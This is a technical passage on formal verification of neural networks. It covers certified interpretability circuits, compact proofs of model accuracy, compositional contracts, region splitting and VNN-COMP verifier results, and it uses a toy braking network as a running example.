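The engineer's proof about h1 is an input robustness proof with δ = 0.1, and it fixes h2 at 0, a value someone chose. Patching robustness addresses that weakness by letting h2 take any value it reaches on other inputs, here from 0 to 0.5. At (0.5, 0.35, 0.4) the network outputs 0.15, while the circuit's output ranges from 0.15 down to 0.05 as h2 varies. The two outputs differ by up to 0.1, so the circuit is patching-robust at this input for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.05.

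Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into a single network. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. To check patching robustness, they give the two halves separate inputs. The circuit gets the fixed input x, the full network gets any input from the range, and the full network's run supplies the activations for components outside the circuit. A larger version of this encoding checks both guarantees in a single query.

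The search for a circuit applies the deletion algorithm to components instead of input features, working from the later layers to the earlier ones. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee.

### Sampled and certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues compared this search with one that checks each removal only on sample images. They used four small vision networks, including a version of TaxiNet, and built each circuit from three images. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits found by sampling met the input robustness guarantee in the range around those images.

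| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Road signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Digits | About 30 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

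All the certified circuits held throughout the range, which was guaranteed because the search makes only removals that pass the verifier. The sampled search took under a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the range. It is a weak baseline because it tested only the three original images, not altered ones. A search that also sampled altered images might have done better, but it still couldn't have proved anything about the rest of the range.

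The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which suggests that sampling found all but a few of the right components. On digits, at the range in the table, the certified circuit had on average about four neurons that the sampled one lacked, and was missing about one that the sampled one had.

Certified circuits grow quickly as the range widens. When Hadad and colleagues increased the range on digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, which is nearly the whole network. None of the sampled circuits held over that range. On TaxiNet, a range of 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. A circuit this large is certainly faithful, but an engineer learns almost nothing from it about which components matter.

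Patching robustness can have the same drawback. When Hadad and colleagues found circuits by setting components outside the circuit to zero or to their average values, the circuits passed the patching check in 33% to 63% of cases. Circuits from the certified search always passed, but the search took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. On CIFAR-10, the circuits contained about 65 of the 72 filters whichever method produced them.

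These guarantees also leave open the question from the braking example. For the image classifiers, the main experiments limit only how far the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's. Suppose a network scores an image of a 3 at 8 for "3" and 7 for "5". With the tolerance of 2 that Hadad and colleagues used for digits, the circuit may score "3" at only 6, and nothing limits its score for "5". It could meet the guarantee and still choose the wrong digit.

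They therefore repeated the digit experiment with a measure closer to the decision, which requires the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits did much better by this measure, holding in 73% of cases with an average of 5 neurons, compared with 12 for certified circuits. Evidently, many circuits that fail to reproduce a score can still reproduce the choice between two classes. But this measure ignores the other eight digits, so proving that the decision never changes would require comparing the correct class with all nine alternatives.

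### Four kinds of minimality

People usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four with a network of six components that reads two binary inputs, x1 and x2:

```
v1 = x2        v2 = v3 = x1        v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2        v6 = 0
output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6
```

The duplicates cancel and the output is always x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x2 on every input.

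| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it, even though v6 is useless. (The paper's example is the first five components, but that circuit also meets the condition for local minimality.) In the locally minimal circuit, v2 and v3 cancel each other out, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. Nothing can be removed from the circuit of v2 and v4, since neither component works alone, but it is twice the size of the circuit containing only v1.

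The last two circuits also describe different mechanisms. One reads x2 directly, and the other recovers it from x1 and x1 XOR x2. A proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore doesn't establish that it is the only mechanism, or the one an engineer had in mind. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* (Niels and Iván) examined the formal tests that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, and found that a circuit can pass as faithful, complete and minimal while containing a smaller circuit that also passes.

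### When removing one component at a time is enough

For input features, one pass of the deletion algorithm always finds a minimal explanation, because fixing an extra feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Circuits do not always have this property. In the six-component network, v1 alone is faithful, but v1 and v2 together are not. A search that removes components one at a time can therefore stop at a circuit that is much larger than necessary.

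Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, one pass does find a subset-minimal circuit. They prove that a test is monotonic if three conditions hold:

- The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time.
- The range for patching must include the range for inputs.
- If some activations can occur in one part of the network and others in another part, the network must also be able to produce them together.

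Under these conditions, the test lets each component outside the circuit take any value in its range, regardless of the others' values. Moving a component into the circuit only restricts it to its true value, which the test already covered.

The last condition is demanding. For example, a network might compute a − b + c, where a and b are both ReLU(x), c is x, and x lies between 0 and 1. This network violates the condition because it can never produce a = 1 and b = 0 together. The circuit containing only c is patching-robust, because a and b both come from the other input and cancel. Adding a to the circuit makes it fail, because a now comes from x while b still comes from the other input, so they no longer cancel. The braking network satisfies the condition, since h1 depends on speed and distance and h2 on brightness. An engineer has good reason to doubt that a network with duplicated or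 backup components satisfies the condition.

Finding the smallest possible faithful circuit takes more work. With a monotonic test, any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every "blocking set", a set of components whose removal breaks the network. The smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set is therefore the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components in their digit network. This partial list gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and in some runs the ordinary search had already reached that bound.

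### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with network size. They considered ordinary layered networks and removed components by setting them to zero.

Deciding whether a network has a faithful circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete even for one input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but the number of possible circuits doubles with every neuron. If the circuit has to be faithful on every input, checking it means searching for an input on which it fails. This places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP. Limiting the network to a few layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule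 out several kinds of efficient approximation.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input, by contrast, takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some mixed results from automatic circuit discovery. Programs that remove one component at a time are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many useless components. Adolfi and colleagues also connect the gap between circuits that work for one input and circuits that work for all inputs to "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but fails elsewhere.

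The same gap appears when the parts are inputs rather than neurons. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) divided the images for a fixed digit classifier into 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 held-out images, but reproducing the decisions for all possible combinations of block values takes 15.

These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier. Some useful questions also remain manageable. One is whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few components from a suspected group. Adolfi and colleagues show that the computation needed to check this grows steeply only with the size of the group. An engineer who suspects that five attention heads back one another up can therefore test all 31 combinations of them.

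### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of a network can also help prove other properties of the network, such as its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a small transformer reaches at least a certain accuracy over all its possible inputs. The transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

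The model has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so the simplest proof is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the model does the task. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. For the list 20, 23, 5, 22, the head gives about 76% of its attention to 23, 22% to 22 and 2% to 20, so 23 dominates the output.

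This structure makes most of the 17 million cases redundant. Gross and colleagues proved that the model is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain only the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. Checking the simpler lists takes about 34 million operations and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. It also proves that the answer is correct for each list whose simpler versions all pass.

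The next 100 strategies tried were shorter still. Each relies on more of the explanation and assumes the worst possible value for whatever the explanation omits. This is stricter than an ordinary ablation, which replaces the omitted parts with zero or an average.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
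| Check only simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| A shorter proof, with better handling of sums | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same shorter proof without it | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| A shorter proof that also approximates the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers someone who assumes the explanation would still have to observe to describe the model's behaviour. Proofs that leave fewer of these tend to be shorter, which supports the idea that understanding shortens proofs. But the shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy. A guarantee of 70% is of little use for a model that is right more than 99.9% of the time, and some of the short strategies proved almost nothing.

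The two middle rows with 2 million operations show how much a proof's result depends on how it combines its parts. Suppose a score is the sum of a and b − a, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.1. The sum is b, so it is never negative. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 and −1, so the lower bound on the sum is −1. Interval propagation has the same weakness on the maximum network. Gross and colleagues first average the second term over b, which gives 0.05 − a, and add that average to the first term to get exactly 0.05. The remainder, b − 0.05, is at least −0.05, so the total bound becomes 0. To use this method, they had to know which quantities each part of the model mainly depends on.

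A better explanation also leads to a better guarantee for the same amount of work. Some of the short proofs assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern, rising with the size of the number. The more closely a model followed that pattern, the higher the accuracy these proofs could establish for it. An unfaithful explanation produces a weak bound, so an engineer can use the bound to grade the explanation.

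### Small errors with no known pattern

Gross and colleagues' main obstacle was accumulated error. The model computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Approximating the whole product by its main pattern introduced only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have shortened the proof, but the researchers then had to allow for the worst way the four small errors could combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful.

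The problem would probably be worse in a deeper network. Suppose each of ten successive steps can multiply a value by anything from 0.9 to 1.1. If the errors are unrelated and spread evenly over that range, they will typically change the result by a little under 20%. In the worst case, the result is 2.6 times too large, and a proof has to allow for this unless someone can explain why the errors don't all go in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that later work might estimate the typical error instead of guaranteeing a worst-case limit, but an applicant who did this would no longer be proving a specification.

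Their example is also very simple, with no MLPs and no layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations in most transformers. The researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

Researchers have since taken up parts of the idea. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with two groups that analysed the same model and proposed contradictory mechanisms. They compare four approaches to explaining networks by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and judge compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi had helped Gross and colleagues with one of their proofs, so the assessment is not fully independent. Hadad and colleagues list other work from 2025 that analyses learned circuits with proof theory and with abstract interpretation, a method for bounding what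 a program can do. Their own 2026 circuits partly avoid compounding error because the verifier directly bounds the difference between circuit and network, but it does so only for small networks and narrow ranges.

### A verified circuit in a modified language model

An alternative is to change the model until a proof becomes feasible. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with a model the size of GPT-2 small. The task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it, and the proof covers four properties:

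| Property | What the proof has to show |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every listed prompt, the circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program. |
| Necessity | For each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing it changes the choice. |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice. |
| Robustness | Changing each of the final activations by up to ε never alters the choice. |

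All four concern the choice between the two marks, so the proof shows that the decisions agree, not that the outputs are close. It doesn't rule out a third word scoring higher than either mark.

For robustness, Somani calculates how far the final activations can move before the choice changes. Each possible answer t has a list of weights u_t that turns the final activations into its score. If y is the chosen answer, the certified radius is:

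```
radius = smallest value, over every other answer t, of
         (score of y − score of t) / (sum of |u_y − u_t| over all activations)
```

In the braking network, the final activations h1 and h2 have weights 1 and −0.2 for braking, and "do not brake" has a constant score of 0.1. At (0.5, 0.35, 0.4), the braking score is 0.15, so braking leads by 0.05. The absolute weights sum to 1.2, which gives a radius of 0.05/1.2, or about 0.042. The worst change within this radius lowers h1 to about 0.108 and raises h2 to about 0.042, which brings the braking score down to exactly 0.1. The decision therefore stays the same if each activation changes by less than the radius, whatever causes the change. Changing to full brightness moves h2 by 0.5 and reverses the decision.

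The formula applies only if the scores are a weighted sum of the final activations. Language models usually apply layer normalisation first, which involves square roots and division. Somani trained a model whose attention and activation functions are easier to verify, then removed all 25 normalisation steps by further training, which barely affected how well the model predicted text. He also replaced the two attention heads in the circuit with short programs that select words by their identity and position, and adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' results to the rest of the model.

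The final circuit has three connections, from the input words to the first MLP, from that MLP to one program, and from the program to the scores. All four properties hold on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each mark. Removing any one connection changes the choice on 640 of the prompts. The smallest certified radius is 0.015, above the required 0.01, and the whole check takes 67 seconds.

Somani points out that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to confirm its choices. Exact arithmetic adds the guarantee about continuous changes to the activations. The proof does not extend to other prompts, and a solver found a counterexample among very short artificial inputs outside the list.

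The proof also concerns a modified model, so it does not show that the original attention heads carried out the same steps as the programs, or that the original model had a circuit with three connections. Somani first tried to find exact circuits without installing programs, testing each candidate on prompts he had not used in the search. His last quotation circuit had 17 connections and made one mistake in 512 prompts. He concluded that "we must build the object we can verify".

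The search went much worse on a second task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. The algorithm is essentially the same, since the model has to find the opening mark and copy its type. One circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and the next on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 of its new prompts, but it had 340 connections and contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani tested this circuit but has not verified any bracket circuit at this scale. In a model with only about 8,000 parameters, he verified small circuits for both tasks. He attributes the difference at the larger scale to how the model spreads the two behaviours over its components, not to the difficulty of the tasks.

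Each connection in the verified circuit is necessary within that circuit, but the model as a whole can usually choose the right mark without the programs. Before installing them, Somani removed the two heads they would replace, and the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right because other components could do the same job. He got the same figure when he removed the programs from the finished model. Freezing the other weights ensured that training did not create a new way around the programs. In Somani's earlier attempts, retraining the whole model restored the right answers but left it able to produce them without the programs.

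An engineer who wants to rely on such a proof therefore has to deploy the modified model and retest everything else it does, since Somani measured its general ability only by how well it predicts text.

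## Combining proofs about parts into a claim about the whole

Each proof so far covers one part of the problem, such as one circuit on a narrow range of images. Whoever approves the car needs a claim about the whole, for instance that it brakes whenever it is approaching something much too fast. To build that claim from the proofs, an engineer has to state what each part contributes in a form the next part can use.

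### Contracts between parts

A contract states what a part guarantees about its output, given what it may assume about its input. Suppose the requirement is that the car brakes whenever closing speed exceeds distance by at least 0.3. The engineer can prove one contract for each node of the braking network:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.3 | h1 ≥ 0.3 |
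| h2 = ReLU(x3 − 0.5) | x3 ≤ 1 | h2 ≤ 0.5 |
| y = h1 − 0.2·h2 | h1 ≥ 0.3 and h2 ≤ 0.5 | y ≥ 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |

The proofs about the hidden nodes establish the bounds that the output node's proof assumes, so y is at least 0.2. This is above the threshold of 0.1, and the car brakes. The remaining assumptions concern only the inputs. The one about speed and distance comes from the requirement, and the one about brightness comes from the declared domain. If a faulty camera delivered a brightness of 2, h2 would be 1.5 and y could be as low as 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the car might not brake even though all three proofs would still be correct.

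If the requirement uses 0.15 instead of 0.3, the same steps give h1 ≥ 0.15 and y ≥ 0.05, which is not enough to prove that the car brakes. The requirement is in fact false, because the car does not brake at the earlier counterexample, (0.5, 0.35, 1).

A requirement can be true even when the contracts don't combine to prove it. Suppose the engineer had proved only that h2 is at most 1.2, which is true but loose. The bound for the original requirement would then be 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, and the proof would fail even though the car always brakes. So when contracts don't combine, she has to look for a counterexample in the whole network before she can tell whether to repair the network or tighten a contract.

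*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the general rule for two components. If one component has property P whenever assumption A holds, and the other guarantees A, then the two together have P. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is finding a suitable A. It must be strong enough to ensure that the first component has P, but weak enough for the second to guarantee.

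The same rule can combine a proof about a network with a proof about the machine around it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives a specification for the network alone. A neural network verifier then proves that the network meets this specification. Engineers separately use a theorem prover (a program that checks proofs people write) to prove that any network meeting the specification keeps the system safe. For the car, this second proof would involve stopping distances but not the network's weights. Engineers write the specification once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both tools. This reduces the risk that the two proofs rely on slightly different versions.

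### Splitting a proof between layers

In the braking network, good assumptions are easy to find because the hidden nodes have meanings. For networks without such nodes, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for assumptions in the states of the ReLU nodes. A layer pattern fixes some nodes in one layer as active or inactive and ignores the rest. The pattern "h1 inactive", for example, splits the proof that the car never brakes needlessly into two steps:

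```
speed is no greater than distance  ⇒  h1 is inactive
h1 is inactive                     ⇒  the car does not brake
```

Such patterns cannot express every useful assumption. For example, the pattern "h1 active and h2 inactive" guarantees only that y is above 0, but braking requires y to be above 0.1. Gopinath and colleagues left patterns with other thresholds to future work.

To find a pattern, they ran the network on many examples and recorded which nodes in a layer were active and what the network decided. They then trained a decision tree to predict the decision from the states of the nodes. Each branch that led to only one decision became a candidate pattern, which they gave to the Reluplex verifier. If the verifier found a counterexample, they fixed the states of more nodes and tried again.

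The researchers applied this to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU nodes and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. They used one network and three specifications, each requiring "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs.

For one specification, all 195 known examples in the region that had the specified advisory followed the same pattern in the fifth layer. Reluplex took 5 minutes to prove that inputs following the pattern always receive the advisory, and 2 minutes to prove that all inputs in the region follow the pattern. Proving the specification directly took 31 minutes.

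No single pattern covered the whole region for the other two specifications, so the researchers divided it further and checked the pieces in parallel. For the harder specification, the best pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 examples. A direct proof had run for 12 hours without an answer, while the pieces that followed the pattern took an hour in total and the longest remaining job took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For the other specification, a direct proof took 5 hours, the pieces covered by the pattern took 6 minutes, and every other job took at most an hour and a half. Because the jobs ran in parallel, these times understate the total computation.

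A pattern that shortens a proof may still explain very little. For the 7-minute proof, the researchers had to fix the states of 48 of the 50 nodes in a layer, and nobody has interpreted that combination. Another pattern led to a readable property. When the distance and angles between the two aircraft were fixed at certain values, their speeds made no difference to the advisory. Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about.

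### Specifications that nobody can write in pixels

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that uses camera images to suggest where a car should steer next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixel values, so they stated the condition at a layer near the output.

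A small classifier, trained on labelled images, uses the activations of one layer of the network to detect whether the road bends right. The verifier searches for activations at which the classifier detects a right bend but the rest of the network outputs steering far to the left. If there are none, the network will not steer far left on any image of a right bend that the classifier labels correctly. The verifier does not need to analyse the earlier layers, which may contain millions of neurons.

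Verification still requires bounds on the activations that can occur. Bounds that allow for every possible image are safe but too wide, because they also cover images of pure noise. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the range of each activation on training images from a stretch of German motorway, and assumed that activations would stay within those ranges. A monitor in the car warns when an activation leaves its range, and the proof applies only while there is no warning.

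With this assumption, they proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in that case, and they suspected that the problem was in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. The network had probably discarded that information before its last layers, so a contract at those layers could not refer to it.

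The strength of a contract on a learned concept depends on the evidence that the classifier detects the concept. When the classifier misses a right bend, the proof does not cover that image, and the network might steer left. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability of such a miss and limit the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ. The guarantee can sound stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not just those with right bends. If 20% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses one bend in 20, γ is only 1%, but the proof leaves out 5% of the images that the specification is about. False alarms don't weaken the guarantee, since they only make the verifier check more activations.

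Engineers can estimate γ only by testing, so the combined claim is statistical even though one half of it is a proof. Concept leakage, described earlier, is another difficulty because a contract on a concept does not cover other information that the concept's score carries.

A margin can allow for small errors in a concept. Suppose a camera supplies an h1 that is always within 0.05 of the true surplus speed. If the true surplus is at least 0.3, h1 is at least 0.25 and y at least 0.15, so the car still brakes. If the error could reach 0.1, y could fall to 0.1, and the car might not brake. If tests support the 0.05 limit for all but 1 in 1,000 of these scenes, the claim about braking also has up to 1 exception in 1,000. If the contract for h2 has the same failure rate, the combined claim may have up to 2 exceptions in 1,000, because the two contracts may fail on different scenes.

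### Splitting a proof by region

Because a ReLU network is linear once the states of its nodes are fixed, an engineer can divide the inputs by activation pattern and prove the specification separately in each region. The braking network has four regions:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x1 > x2 and x3 > 0.5 | x1 − x2 − 0.2·x3 + 0.1 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 > x2 and x3 ≤ 0.5 | x1 − x2 |
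| Inactive | Active | x1 ≤ x2 and x3 > 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.2·x3 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x1 ≤ x2 and x3 ≤ 0.5 | 0 |

Speed can exceed distance by 0.3 only where h1 is active. There, y is at least 0.2 in bright scenes and at least 0.3 in dim ones, so the car always brakes.

In *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, Schlüter and Nolte (2022) show how to rewrite any ReLU network as a program of if-statements, one for each ReLU node, and follow every path through it. This produces a decision tree that has a linear formula at the end of each path and gives the same output as the network on every input.

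The difficulty is again the number of cases, which can double with every extra node. A network with 50 ReLU nodes can have up to 2^50 on/off patterns, or over 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 36 years to check them all.

Many of these patterns never occur. An example network in Schlüter and Nolte's paper has two inputs and seven ReLU nodes, which would give 128 patterns if every combination could occur, but only 13 can. If all 50 nodes are in one layer and read the same two inputs, at most 1,276 patterns can occur, because 50 straight lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 pieces. But in deeper networks with more inputs, the number of possible patterns still tends to grow exponentially, and Schlüter and Nolte expect that complete trees will probably always scale poorly.

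They therefore propose partial trees, which follow some paths to the output and stop others at a hidden layer. An engineer can then expand only the regions that matter for her specification. Many verifiers similarly calculate bounds for a large group of regions at once and split the group only if the bounds are too loose. For example, a single interval calculation proved the braking requirement above without separating bright scenes from dim ones. With either method, the engineer also has to show that the regions she has checked cover the whole declared domain.

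### Splitting a proof by case

Another option is to let small networks handle the easy cases. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (2025), train one or more small networks alongside a large one. Each answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the final answer is the highest:

```
answer = max(small network 1, ..., small network n, large network)
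```

If any small network answers yes, the final answer is yes. A program can convert a small network into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one yes-or-no input at a time. The program can then quickly prove properties of the network, such as that a person's gender never affects its answer. This works only for very small networks. With 10 hidden nodes, conversion took 0.02 seconds for 5 inputs and about 45 minutes for 25.

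Suppose a small network for the car answers "brake" whenever closing speed exceeds distance by more than 0.2, and the original braking network serves as the large one. If all inputs are equally likely, the small network accounts for about 83% of the decisions to brake. Analyzing the small network alone is also enough to prove the requirement with 0.3, because the large network can add a "brake" but never cancel one. That analysis cannot prove that the car never brakes needlessly, because a decision not to brake always depends on the large network too.

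Brassart and Simon tested the method on four collections of tabular data. The results below are for one small network, trained before the large one:

| Dataset | Positive decisions covered by the small network | Positive decisions of the whole model that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94% | 23% |
| Diabetes | 87% | 29% |
| Titanic | 80% | 22% |
| Compas | 75% | 34% |

With three small networks, coverage rose to between 87% and 97%. But a decision that engineers can verify may still be wrong, and the large network cannot correct a small network's false positive. Brassart and Simon reduced these errors by penalising them more heavily in training, but this also lowered coverage. The combined models were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks on three of the datasets and equally accurate on Compas.

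The coverage figures measure how often a small network made the decision, not how often someone verified it. Adult has 113 yes-or-no inputs after conversion, far more than the 25 in the largest timing test. The method's practical advantage is that it identifies the remaining cases, so if only the large network answers yes, the system can flag the decision for a person to check.

### Why combined bounds become loose

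Like interval propagation, contracts that list a separate range for each value lose the relations between values. Suppose one part of a network outputs two activations, a and b, which each vary from 0 to 1 but are always equal. The next part computes a − b, which is always 0. A proof that uses only the separate ranges can show only that a − b is between −1 and 1.

The engineer can fix this by adding the relation a − b = 0 to the contract. Cheng and colleagues found that separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, and in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. They could not record every relation because the monitor has to check each one while the car is driving, and a layer of 50 neurons has 49 neighbouring pairs but 1,225 pairs in total.

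Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose an engineer replaces each layer with a simpler description that is off by at most 0.01, and each later layer can double any error it receives. The bound after k layers is:

```
error(k) = 2·error(k − 1) + 0.01,   with error(0) = 0
```

This gives bounds of 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and so on, reaching 10.23 after ten layers. By then the first layer's error of 0.01 has grown to 5.12, half the total. If each layer passed errors on unchanged, the bound would be only 0.10, and if each layer halved them, it would stay below 0.02. Halving the error in each description would only reduce the bound from 10.23 to about 5.1, so limiting how much each layer can amplify errors helps much more. As with the compact proofs described earlier, the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

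### How large a network verifiers can handle

Every split can make the bounds looser, so it is better to use as few parts as the verifier allows. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the specification or by finding a counterexample. These are its results on four of the sets:

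| Networks | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generators of driving images, up to 68 million parameters | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers, up to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 47. In 2019, splitting proofs saved Gopinath and colleagues hours on one of these networks, but faster verifiers and hardware have since removed much of the need for splitting on networks of this size.

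The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five numbers can vary, so the verifier has few dimensions to search. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and some of its specifications let just one pixel change. The choice of problems also affects the success rates. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that a fast method could already verify, and α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve almost a third of the problems in the last set within 1,000 seconds.

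Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Some of the incorrect results were missing or invalid counterexamples, which would not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. A false proof is more serious, because every conclusion that depends on the falsely proved contract loses its support. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

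The competition also introduced a specification format that can refer to several networks or to several runs of the same one. An engineer needs this, for example, to state that a replacement network stays close to the original.

Transformers are still much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition's dedicated set have only two or three layers of three attention heads each, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. Ladner and colleagues cite 2026 work by Duong and colleagues on assume-guarantee proofs for neural networks and on verifying large GPT models.

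Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP that follows it. Each block has a contract that its outputs lie within a calculated range if its input activations lie within a certain box. The contracts can be chained if each block's output range fits inside the next block's box. The verifier must also prove that each block's replacement network is accurate throughout its box.

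If one block's activations are proven to stay between −1.2 and 1.2, but the proof for the next block only covers inputs between −1 and 1, the two proofs can't be combined. Widening the second block's input range to ±1.2 fixes this, but it also widens the range of that block's outputs, which may then exceed the input range covered by the proof for the block after it. Engineers can also use more computation to get tighter bounds, or retrain a block so that its outputs vary less. Ladner and Althoff have not yet combined their bounds for individual layers into a proof about a whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the input ranges they used were about five times too small.

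## Judging what remains unexplained and deciding on use

Proofs about a network usually leave gaps, even when they can be combined. The verifier may run out of time on some inputs, some components may have no known meaning, and a bound may be too loose to settle the decision. Whoever approves the car has to find out how often these gaps will matter on the road and whether the car is safe enough despite them.

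### Accounting for the remainder

The unexplained remainder is everything that the partial explanations leave uncovered, whether inputs, components or error. An engineer can account for it in five steps:

1. List the inputs in the declared domain for which she has no proof, and any inputs outside the domain that the system may still meet.
2. List the components outside the proposed mechanism, and measure how often they change the decision.
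3. Take the error bound of each explanation, and measure how often the decision is close enough to the threshold for that error to reverse it.
4. Estimate from operating records how often each of these situations occurs, and test the system in them to see how often it fails.
5. Compare the total with the acceptable failure rate. Then restrict the system, monitor it, give it a backup or reject it.

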